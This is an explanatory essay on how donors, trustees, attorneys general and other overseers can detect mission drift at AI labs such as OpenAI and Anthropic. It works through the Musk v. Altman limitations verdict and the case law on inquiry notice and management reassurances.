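# How overseers of AI labs can detect mission drift when management keeps reassuring them

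## Mission drift and the people who are meant to notice it

Mission drift happens when an organisation's conduct, structure or spending gradually departs from its stated purpose, often while the stated purpose stays the same. People mostly use the term for charities and social enterprises. For example, a hospital has drifted if it opened to treat the poor and now fills its beds with paying patients. The idea matters for AI because some labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have committed in writing to something other than profit. The mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The charter of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

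Neither sentence includes a way to measure whether a lab is following it. A lab could raise a hundred billion dollars, rush a product out or shut itself down, and its executives could defend any of these as serving the mission. So the lab's overseers have to judge. They are the people and institutions outside its management with a power or duty to hold it to its mission, whether donors, non-executive directors, trustees, attorneys general, regulators or investors.

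### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no owners or shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money that donations could not supply, and it capped investors' returns. According to the podcast hosts in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), the earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Frazier's *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025) recounts that chief executive Sam Altman explored ending the nonprofit's oversight in late 2024, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders'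 financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. After the change, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation controls the Group through special rights to appoint every member of its board and replace them at any time, rather than through its 26% stake.

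Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it has no charity above it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes how control is split between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders. The Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining board seats. Public shareholders divide the rest of the votes, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for one designated seat of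 the Trust's four and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

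### Drift in control, in money and staff, and in safety commitments

Drift in legal structure and control shifts the power to decide, or the duty that goes with it, away from the mission. Frazier quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary, under which the duty to the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The rule is weaker in a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the mission against returns. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier in May 2025 that the restructuring plan at that time would end the company's enforceable obligation to put the public ahead of profit. The final version kept part of that obligation. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general announced that directors of the new company may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety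 and security issues. The balancing rule applies to other issues, and overseers could not detect this change by reading the mission statement.

Money and staff can move out of a nonprofit without any change to anyone's legal duties. After OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it moved the employees who worked on research and products there from the nonprofit, which let it pay them in equity. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, said on a podcast that by April 2025 the nonprofit had only about $30 million, while the business was valued at $300 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the nonprofit's loss, because the nonprofit also controlled the business and had a claim on its profits above the cap. After the restructuring, OpenAI put the nonprofit Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, so on paper a good deal of wealth has moved back. But the people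 who build the systems work for the company, and a charity has less control over its main activity than its founding documents suggest when another organisation employs the people who carry it out.

The clearest example of drift in safety commitments is OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the governance of mission-driven organisations at Tufts University, pointed out in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* that the mission was once to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to generate a financial return. The current version keeps the benefit to humanity but also drops the language about returns. Ebrahim thinks this makes the mission effectively meaningless, which seems too strong. A mission statement is a poor guide to how a model is tested before release, and the same restructuring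 left OpenAI's safety committee with authority to halt a release. Evidence about conduct would count for more, but what exists is second-hand. Chan Loui reported hearing from former employees that OpenAI had skipped safety protocols in the race to AGI. Still, the wording matters in practice. Frazier notes that courts in California and Delaware may consider outside statements when they judge whether an organisation has kept to its founding articles, so deleting "safely" leaves one less commitment to hold the lab to. Ebrahim also found that the change drew surprisingly little attention at the trial or in the press.

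An organisation may change its mission, and doing so openly is not drift. In an open change, the people with the authority to make it decide on it and record what they are giving up, and anyone with a legal right to object gets the chance. Charities have less freedom to change their mission than companies do. Chan Loui explained that if a charity can no longer pursue its purpose, under the law its new purpose should stay as close to the original as possible. Even if it was a bad decision, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring looks much more like an authorised change than like drift, because the company announced it, negotiated for nearly a year with two attorneys general, and its board approved it unanimously. Ebrahim's narrower complaint is that the attorneys general owe the public their reasons. He describes no comparable announcement for the loss of the word "safely".

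Mission drift is harder to distinguish from a deliberate change of mission when it happens in many steps. Each step can have approval and a sensible reason, even if no one ever decided to turn the charity of 2015 into the company of today.

### What each overseer can see and do

Most overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic draw their powers from charity law, company law or a contract. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, instead enforces the EU's AI Act, whatever a lab's mission. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Anthropic's Trust has more limited access to information. It must receive advance notice of certain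 actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation by the pseudonymous blogger loops.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Public records, and what management tells them | Stop giving; sue, if they do it in time | Tufts Now |
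| OpenAI Foundation's board | Most of what reaches the Group's board, since most directors sit on both | Appoint and replace the Group's directors; halt a model's release through its safety committee | OpenAI; Transformer |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of certain major actions | Elect and remove a majority of directors | loops; Anthropic |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Documents they request from the charity | Investigate, sue, seek new directors for the charity | Chicago Booth Review |
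| European Commission | Results of its own model evaluations | Restrict market access; impose fines | The Next Web |
| Investors | Securities filings, once a lab sells shares to the public | Sell; at Anthropic, vote without deciding the result | Lichtenberg |

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's board is the strongest of these, but it also has the plainest conflict of interest. OpenAI lists seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, as also sitting on the board of the company they oversee. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's board without a vote. OpenAI undertook to move a second director into the same position by October 2026. "How can the board oversee itself?" Ebrahim asks. The overlap does give the Foundation's directors a view of the business that a detached charity board would lack. It is also unclear whether their power over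 the Group's directors is exclusive. Transformer reported that the attorney general described a sole power to appoint and remove those directors, but Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, calls the right to fire them non-exclusive.

Anthropic's trustees have the opposite problem. They hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July, so they have no shares to protect by ignoring problems. But they are far removed from the company's work. The company's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and they act mainly through the directors they choose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority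 of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month. In early October loops counted three Trust appointees among six sitting directors, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie, and the seat was still empty when the company filed to go public. For about five months, then, the Trust was entitled to a board majority, but its appointees held only half the votes. A trustee's personal ties to the company can also weaken independence. In August a trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. This isn't evidence that Cuéllar went easy on the company, but it shows that a trustee can be overseeing a future employer.

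The attorneys general have powers over charities that nobody else in the table has. Chan Loui believes that they can dismiss a nonprofit's board and appoint a new one, though she conceded that directors' insurance would probably cover most personal penalties. They might not go that far against a company of OpenAI's size, and Frazier argues that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold corporations to account. They also don't have the same leverage over labs that were never charities, among which Ebrahim names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

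### Why asking management is not enough

All these overseers depend on the people who run a lab for most of what they know about it. Economists call this information asymmetry. Management knows facts about the lab that its overseers do not, such as whether a team cut a safety test short, how much computing power went to safety research, and what the company promised a large customer.

Legal authority does not guarantee that overseers get accurate information from management. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had full formal control, fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors lost their seats. At Anthropic the information gap has extended to the terms of oversight. Days before the company's filing, Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal wrote in *Wer bei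 Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) that the company had not disclosed the provisions that govern the Trust.

Management often gives overseers reassurances instead of facts. A reassurance here is a statement that the lab is keeping to its mission, offered without the means to check it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced its restructuring, OpenAI described itself as still a nonprofit "dedicated to that same mission". That may well be true, but a manager who has abandoned the mission has at least as much reason to make this claim as one who has kept to it. The claim therefore leaves an overseer about as well informed as before. Economists develop this point in the theory of cheap talk, which deals with messages that people can send without giving anything up.

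Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Her examples are specific enough for an outsider to test, at least in principle. One is that security experts directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. But these examples describe good things the product has done, and a lab could have many of those while drifting from its mission. The company also chose both the goals and the evidence.

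An overseer who believes a reassurance can also lose the right to sue by waiting too long. The law sets a limitations period for filing a claim. Suppose the period is three years, and a charity moves its researchers into a commercial arm in 2021. If the period started then, a donor who sues in 2026 is two years late. The claim might survive through tolling, which pauses or delays the period for a reason the law recognises, such as management hiding the move. But the law can also treat people as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have known, which is called constructive knowledge. If newspapers covered the move in 2021, a court may decide that the donor has known since then, whatever the executives said in private. A federal court decided Musk v. Altman on timing in May 2026, holding that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued too late.

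An overseer whom management keeps reassuring needs to know when they would count as having known about the drift, and what they should have been checking instead of asking management.

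## Worked example: why Musk's suit against OpenAI was too late

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland, California, decided unanimously that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Much of the three weeks of testimony was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, but the jurors never reached that question, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

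The lawsuit did make many private documents public. For most of the important dates, anyone can now compare what Musk saw with what OpenAI's leaders told him and what they wrote privately. Gonzalez Rogers set out most of this material in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of 15 January 2026, published by FindLaw. Both sides accept that the documents exist but disagree about what they mean.

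### Musk's donations and the terms he says came with them

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and co-chaired it with Sam Altman. He gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. He says he gave the money on two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use.

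Those terms matter because a gift made for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust, which a court can enforce, while a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), the judge gave jurors the example that money given to a hospital for research into a particular disease creates a trust, but money given to the hospital generally does not. OpenAI maintained that Musk's gifts were general. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted donations.

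### What Musk saw and what stayed private

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take more capital than they could raise from donors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate. On 20 September Musk emailed them that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to the nonprofit, saying that otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who also worked for Musk.

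Brockman was keeping private notes at the time. That September he asked himself what would take him, financially, to $1 billion. In November, after he and Altman reaffirmed their commitment to Musk, Brockman talked with Sutskever and wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

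The notes are the best evidence that the reassurances were insincere, but they don't prove it. Brockman was arguing with himself, and in some entries he wrote only that "maybe" OpenAI should become a for-profit. Altman was still working on ways to fund the nonprofit in January 2018, and the for-profit arm did not appear until 16 months after the November notes. Gonzalez Rogers said only that the notes could be read to suggest an intention to deceive. On timing, the notes help Musk by showing that something was hidden from him, but an overseer's deadline depends on what the overseer could find out, and Musk had other evidence.

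| Event | What Musk could see | What OpenAI's leaders told him | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017: Musk threatens to stop funding | Co-founders leaning towards a for-profit affiliate | Altman is "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit; Brockman would like to continue with it | Brockman's note about reaching $1 billion |
| November 2017 to January 2018: talks on fundraising | Proposals for raising more in donations | OpenAI will try its best to remain a nonprofit | Brockman's notes about wanting the "b-corp" |
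| 31 August 2018: Altman sends a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP | The draft itself, which he did not answer | The proposed terms of a for-profit arm | A plan for a commercial venture that Altman had shared with Microsoft in March |
| 6 to 11 March 2019: OpenAI launches OpenAI LP | A draft announcement, then the public one | Investors "should never expect a profit"; the mission comes ahead of returns | A profit cap "north of $250 billion" |
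| After March 2019: OpenAI moves its assets | That the for-profit arm existed | Nothing about the transfer, on the evidence before the judge in January | The move of all employees and "substantially all" intellectual property out of the nonprofit |
| September 2020: Musk posts that Microsoft has "captured" OpenAI | Reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model | A reply from Altman, which the January order does not quote | Microsoft notes from October that "we are effectively owning", presumably, OpenAI |
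| Late 2022: Musk's "bait and switch" text | A company with two large Microsoft investments behind it | No reassurance that the January order quotes | A plan of February 2022, shared with Microsoft, to remove the nonprofit from formal control |

The judge wrote that no evidence suggested Altman had told Musk about the profit cap or the asset transfer. The other entries in the last column are internal papers or exchanges with Microsoft, and FindLaw's text of the order doesn't indicate that Musk saw them at the time.

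The line about never expecting a profit comes from a message Altman sent Musk on 6 March 2019. It may have accurately described how OpenAI warned its investors, since people who fund a risky laboratory shouldn't count on getting their money back. But Musk needed to know what investors would be entitled to if the laboratory succeeded. Under the cap, the nonprofit would receive its share of the remaining returns only after investors had taken more than $250 billion. Four months after the message, Microsoft invested $1 billion for rights to as much as $20 billion of profit. A donor who read Altman's line as a limit on private gain would have been badly wrong.

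Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, spotted the problem in March 2018, when Altman's plan for a commercial venture reached the company. He wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Scott couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. Musk had left OpenAI's board a few weeks before. He had agreed to go on donating and advising, but he no longer had a seat at the meetings where he could have asked about the plans.

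### Why the judge left timing to a jury

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial, a step called summary judgment. A court may do this only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about a fact that matters, and it must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants a trial. Courts have described the burden on the side seeking summary judgment as "extremely difficult" in disputes over when someone had notice of a fraud.

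OpenAI argued that Musk had discovered the alleged fraud in 2017, or in 2019 at the latest. For 2017, it cited his sworn testimony that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not think this settled the matter, because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk after he voiced his doubts, and he had then given OpenAI millions more. A jury might therefore believe that he had suspected fraud without yet knowing of it. For 2019, OpenAI cited the term sheet, the draft announcement and Microsoft's public investment. Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that its "bare bones" disclosures had hidden how high the cap was and how much had left the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that a jury should choose between these competing narratives.

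The reassurances therefore helped Musk in January. They gave him a plausible reason for not having known, which was enough to get him a trial. He still had to persuade the jurors that the reason was good enough, given everything else he had seen. (How far the law generally lets a reassurance delay the deadline is a separate matter, with its own doctrines.)

In its motion, OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to bring the charitable trust claim because he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds. The firms that run these funds, such as Fidelity and Vanguard, take legal ownership of a donation and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. OpenAI did not challenge the claim's timing in the motion. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument, holding that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it and that Musk did not lose this right by giving through an intermediary.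 California's attorney general had already refused him permission to sue on the state's behalf, so the claim would have ended without this ruling.

### The claims that reached the jury

Musk and his AI company, xAI, began with 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. The court dismissed about half of them early on, including breach of an express contract, self-dealing and racketeering. In October 2025 Musk dropped the claim that he and OpenAI had an implied contract and pursued the claim of unjust enrichment, which alleged that OpenAI had kept a benefit it should in fairness return. The January order removed two claims against Microsoft. It let the fraud and constructive fraud claims go forward, but neither was among the three claims that went to the jury in May.

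Those three claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and aiding and abetting the breach, against Microsoft. Without the fraud claims, Brockman's notes mattered less, because fraud depends on whether the speaker knew a statement was false. The breach of trust claim depended mainly on what OpenAI did with the charity's money and assets, and a donor could observe much of that more easily than Brockman's state of mind.

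### Counting back from August 2024

Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024. The charitable trust claim had a three-year limitations period, so its cut-off date was 5 August 2021. The unjust enrichment claim had a two-year period, so its cut-off date was 5 August 2022. Musk did not sue Microsoft until 14 November 2024, and that claim had a three-year period, so its cut-off date was 14 November 2021. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before its cut-off date that he had it.

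The same sum can be done forwards, from the moment of notice.

| If Musk had notice in | A two-year period ended in | A three-year period ended in | A suit filed on 5 August 2024 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | March 2021 | March 2022 | Late for both |
| September 2020 | September 2022 | September 2023 | Late for both |
| Late 2022 | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | In time for both |

If the announcement of OpenAI LP gave Musk notice, his time to sue over the charitable trust ran out in March 2022. That was before ChatGPT existed and ten months before the Microsoft deal that he says alerted him to the problem. This is a harsh result for anyone overseeing an organisation that changes in small steps, because the deadline can pass while the drift still looks modest. The result is less harsh if the September 2020 post gave him notice, because he still had about eight months after the January 2023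 deal to file.

Musk also lost some time by withdrawing an earlier suit. He sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew the case on 11 June, a day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court eight weeks later. If Musk had notice in 2019 or 2020, the delay makes no difference, because a claim with a three-year limit was already late in February 2024. The delay could have mattered if the three years ran from Microsoft's second investment, in March 2021, because they would have ended in March 2024, after he filed the state suit but before he filed the federal one.

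### Musk's best case

Musk said he was supportive at first, then suspicious, and certain only in 2023. His behavior lends weight to this account. After he confronted his co-founders in 2017 and they reassured him, he kept paying the rent for three more years, which would be odd if he had already concluded that he was the victim of a fraud. He said Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 hadn't struck him as a problem, but the 2023 investment did. His lawyer, Steven Molo, called it a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument to the jury, Piedmont Exedra reported.

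The figures give that argument some force. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The first two deals capped its return at $20 billion and $12 billion. The third began with a cap of $60 billion, which was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, enough to double it in about four years. A limit that keeps growing protects a charity much less than a fixed one. Musk could also say that the earlier deals looked tolerable partly because OpenAI hadn't told him about the assets it had moved or the size of the overall cap.

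The argument from gradual change is the one other overseers would most want to use, but it has a weakness. It needs a later step that differs in kind from the earlier ones. If the 2023 deal was only a larger version of the 2019 one, a donor should have started asking questions in 2019.

### OpenAI's best case

OpenAI replied that Musk had seen the important facts and done nothing. He had a draft of the for-profit's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and he answered neither. When the news came out, he asked Altman to "be explicit" that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI argued that this showed he understood the new structure well enough to protect himself from it, yet went on "without crying 'fraud' for years". People close to Musk were also getting information about OpenAI's plans. He was far better placed to investigate than an ordinary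 donor, and could easily have paid for lawyers.

OpenAI also used Musk's own proposals against him. In February 2018 he had suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla", his car company, "as its cash cow". This makes it harder to believe that he saw any link with a profit-making business as a betrayal. It does not refute him completely, because he had insisted during the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain philanthropic, and a charity can take a company's money without becoming a company itself. But it suggests that he was partly bothered by who would be in control, and a jury could reasonably have discounted his story for that reason.

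I think the September 2020 post is the hardest fact for Musk to explain. He wrote that Microsoft's licence "does seem like the opposite of open", and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Openness was one of the two terms he says he attached to his donations. So almost a year before the earliest cut-off date, he was publicly complaining that OpenAI had abandoned a commitment he now says was legally binding. He may not have known then that he had a legal claim, and he had not seen Microsoft's contracts. But the test included what he should have known, and someone who believes a charity has been captured has every reason to ask for the contracts. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, returned to the post repeatedly during the trial.

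The defendants were in a slightly awkward position because they had to argue both that Musk should have noticed a breach years earlier and that there had never been a breach. Both can be true in law, because the question is whether he had grounds to make the accusation, not whether it was right.

Both sides spent much of their closing arguments on honesty instead. Molo told the jurors that if they could not trust Altman, the defendants "cannot win", while OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said that no document or other witness corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Molo was wrong, because a juror could distrust Altman entirely and still find that Musk had sued too late. Distrust may even have made that finding easier, since the less reliable Altman seemed, the less reason Musk had to rely on his word after 2017.

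### What the verdict decided

MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors' form had eight questions, beginning with the limitations periods. According to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors answered "yes" to two questions, finding that the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims were out of time. Under the instructions, they then skipped everything else, including the claim against Microsoft, so they never had to apply the November 2021 date.

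So the jurors thought Musk had notice of the charitable trust claim before 5 August 2021. That rules out the "bait and switch" text and the 2023 deal as the decisive event. The verdict form did not require the jurors to say which earlier event they had in mind. It could have been his suspicions in 2017, the 2018 term sheet, the launch of the for-profit arm, the post about Microsoft, or all of them together.

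The jurors also did not have to decide whether Musk actually knew or merely should have known. They may have thought he was lying about having been reassured, or they may have believed him and decided that a reasonable person would have checked. The difference is important for other overseers, because only the second reading means that an honest, trusting overseer can lose in the same way.

The form also left open whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it and whether Altman and Brockman misled him. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) summarised the verdict as a finding that the defendants "did not breach" the trust, but the jurors made no such finding. On the merits, OpenAI argued that its nonprofit is now worth about $200 billion and can do far more for its mission than donations would have allowed. Musk's side pointed to Brockman's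 stake in the company, worth about $30 billion. The jurors did not have to weigh either point. They also skipped the defences that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants and that his own misconduct should bar him from relief.

Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Her remarks don't contradict her January order, because in January she had to give Musk the benefit of every reasonable doubt about the documents. By May she had heard the witnesses and could decide which account was more likely.

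Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that this would be difficult, since when someone had notice is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that on 26 May his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case, on antitrust claims that the court had set aside for later. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove in court that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, starting with the questions the jurors left blank.

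## When the law treats a reassured person as knowing

The Oakland jurors only had to say whether Musk's knowledge came before or after a given date. Judges in similar cases give reasons. They usually ask when the claim arose, when a reasonable person would have suspected wrongdoing, what a diligent inquiry would then have found, and whether anything paused the limitations period and, if so, when the pause ended. The answers depend partly on whose law applies. California law governed the timing of Musk's claims. Delaware law matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Investors who say a company deceived them about its shares often sue under federal law.

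### When the clock starts

A claim accrues when its last element is in place. If a trustee gives away a charity's property, that is normally the day of the gift, and Delaware starts the limitations period then. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tyson Foods, Inc. Consolidated Shareholder Litigation* (2007), a suit by the meat company's shareholders against its directors, the judge applied a three-year period to breaches of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that directors and trustees owe to the people they serve. The three years run from the harmful act even if the victim doesn't know about it, unless there is a recognised reason for tolling (pausing) the period.

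California starts the period at the same point but makes a large exception, called the discovery rule. Under this rule, the period starts only when the claimant discovers the claim or has reason to discover it. Someone who was reasonably ignorant of a claim for ten years can still sue in time. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 455. Statute of Limitations* (2025), the defendant first shows that the harm happened before the cut-off date, and the claimant must then show that they neither knew of it nor had grounds to suspect it.

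### How little suspicion it takes

Inquiry notice means knowing facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and in California the threshold is low. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled against Christine Jolly, whose mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant with her. By 1978 Jolly had needed surgery for cancer, blamed DES and wanted compensation, but she could not find out which of hundreds of manufacturers had made her mother's pills. In 1980 the court decided in another woman's case that victims could sue the manufacturers as a group, and Jolly sued almost a year later. The court held that she was too late because the one-year period for suing had started in 1978, when she already suspected that someone had wronged her. From then on she had a duty to look for the facts herself.

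Jolly could not name a defendant, had no proof of fault and, until 1980, had no realistic prospect of winning. None of that delayed the start of the limitations period, because only ignorance of the facts can do so, not ignorance of their legal significance. The court accepted that this could be harsh, but answered that evidence disappears with time and that people with claims should pursue them promptly. The Ninth Circuit (2026), to which Musk said he would appeal, quoted the same rule in September when it held that a patient had sued too late over a medical filter.

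Later California decisions found two tests in *Jolly*. The time limit for suing starts to run when the claimant becomes suspicious or when a reasonable person would have, whichever comes first. It can therefore start earlier for a wary overseer than for a trusting one. If a donor emails a friend that a charity "has sold out", the time limit may start to run then, even though nobody else would have worried yet. Musk's testimony that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017 endangered his case for this reason.

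California is more lenient about news coverage. A California appeal court held that a patient had no duty to read newspapers for reports of a drug's side effects, and the Judicial Council of California says more generally that people are not presumed to be suspicious just because the media covered something. So a donor who never saw the stories about a charity's restructuring may still be in time to sue. But once something has made the donor suspicious, California expects them to check the sources available to them, including newspapers.

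Beneficiaries must read more in Delaware. *In re Dean Witter Partnership Litigation* (1998), a Court of Chancery decision about investors in property partnerships, is usually cited for the rule that even a trusting beneficiary must stay reasonably attentive, which includes noticing what annual reports and public filings disclose. The court applied this rule strictly in *Tyson*. The company had disclosed two consulting contracts for former executives in December 2001, and the first shareholder to sue did so in February 2005, about two months too late. The shareholders argued that they could not have known until later that the consultants would do no work. The judge replied that the public contracts already showed what work the company could require.

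Federal courts have not treated investors as knowing everything in print. In *Staehr v. The Hartford Financial Services Group, Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit rejected a lower court's finding that an insurer's investors were on inquiry notice by July 2001. One of the supposed warnings was a directly relevant lawsuit. It was technically public in a courthouse file, but according to the law firm Proskauer, the insurer had left it out of its filings and nobody had publicised it.

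Someone who starts an inquiry and drops it can be worse off in law than someone who never asked. In the California Supreme Court's *Miller v. Bechtel Corp* (1983), Florrie Miller had given up her share of her husband's company stock in their divorce for $147,000, half of the stock's stated value. He later sold the stock for more than $2 million. Her lawyers had asked in 1972 and again in 1973 how the parties had valued the shares. The second lawyer threatened to sue for an answer, but the record contained no reply and nobody pursued the matter. Miller sued in 1978, and the court treated her as knowing whatever a persistent inquiry would have revealed, even assuming that her husband owed her a fiduciary duty to tell the truth about the shares.

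Chief Justice Bird, dissenting, thought that the letters showed only the thoroughness of lawyers new to the case, and that Miller was entitled to rely on her husband. Her objection is fair, because treating questions as proof of suspicion discourages people from asking them. But the majority's rule is the law, and an overseer who sends a question and gets no answer should assume that the time limit for suing has started to run. A refusal to answer can also be a warning. In Boeseke v. Boeseke, another divorce case that reached the California Supreme Court, the trial judge counted a husband's refusal to make any statement about the couple's property among the facts that should have made his wife inquire.

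### When a reassurance removes the duty to inquire

Management's reassurances can cancel a warning, but only if a reasonable person would have relied on them. The leading discussion is the Second Circuit's *LC Capital Partners, LP v. Frontier Insurance Group, Inc.* (2003). Frontier, an insurer, repeatedly found that it had set aside too little money to pay claims. It took charges to correct this of $17.5 million in 1994, $40 million for 1997, and $139 million in December 1998. The chief executive then announced that Frontier had "paid the bill" for growing too fast, and a colleague said that the issue "is now behind us". Eleven months later, Frontier took a fourth charge, of $136 million. Its shares, which had traded above $35, fell below $1.

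The law then gave investors one year from discovery to sue. Frontier's investors sued in July 2000, arguing that the "storm warnings" of December 1998 did not count because management had calmed them. The court agreed that investors may sometimes rely on "reliable words of comfort from management", depending on how serious the disclosed problem is, how likely it is to recur, and whether management has announced substantial steps to prevent it. Frontier failed on all three, because setting aside too little money is about the worst thing an insurer can do, Frontier had done it repeatedly, and its executives named no specific steps to stop it. The court found their statements to be "mere expressions of hope", so the suit was too late.

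The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a bank disclosed a regulator's investigation while announcing that it had changed its policies to meet the investigators' concerns. Investors in that case could reasonably feel reassured. The same contrast applies to AI labs. Suppose a lab moves its research staff out of its charity, and the chief executive says that its commitment to the mission has never been stronger. That reassurance is like Frontier's, and a donor who accepts it after the third such move has little excuse. If the chief executive instead says that the charity can recall the staff at 90 days' notice, and attaches the signed agreement, the donor can reasonably rely on that.

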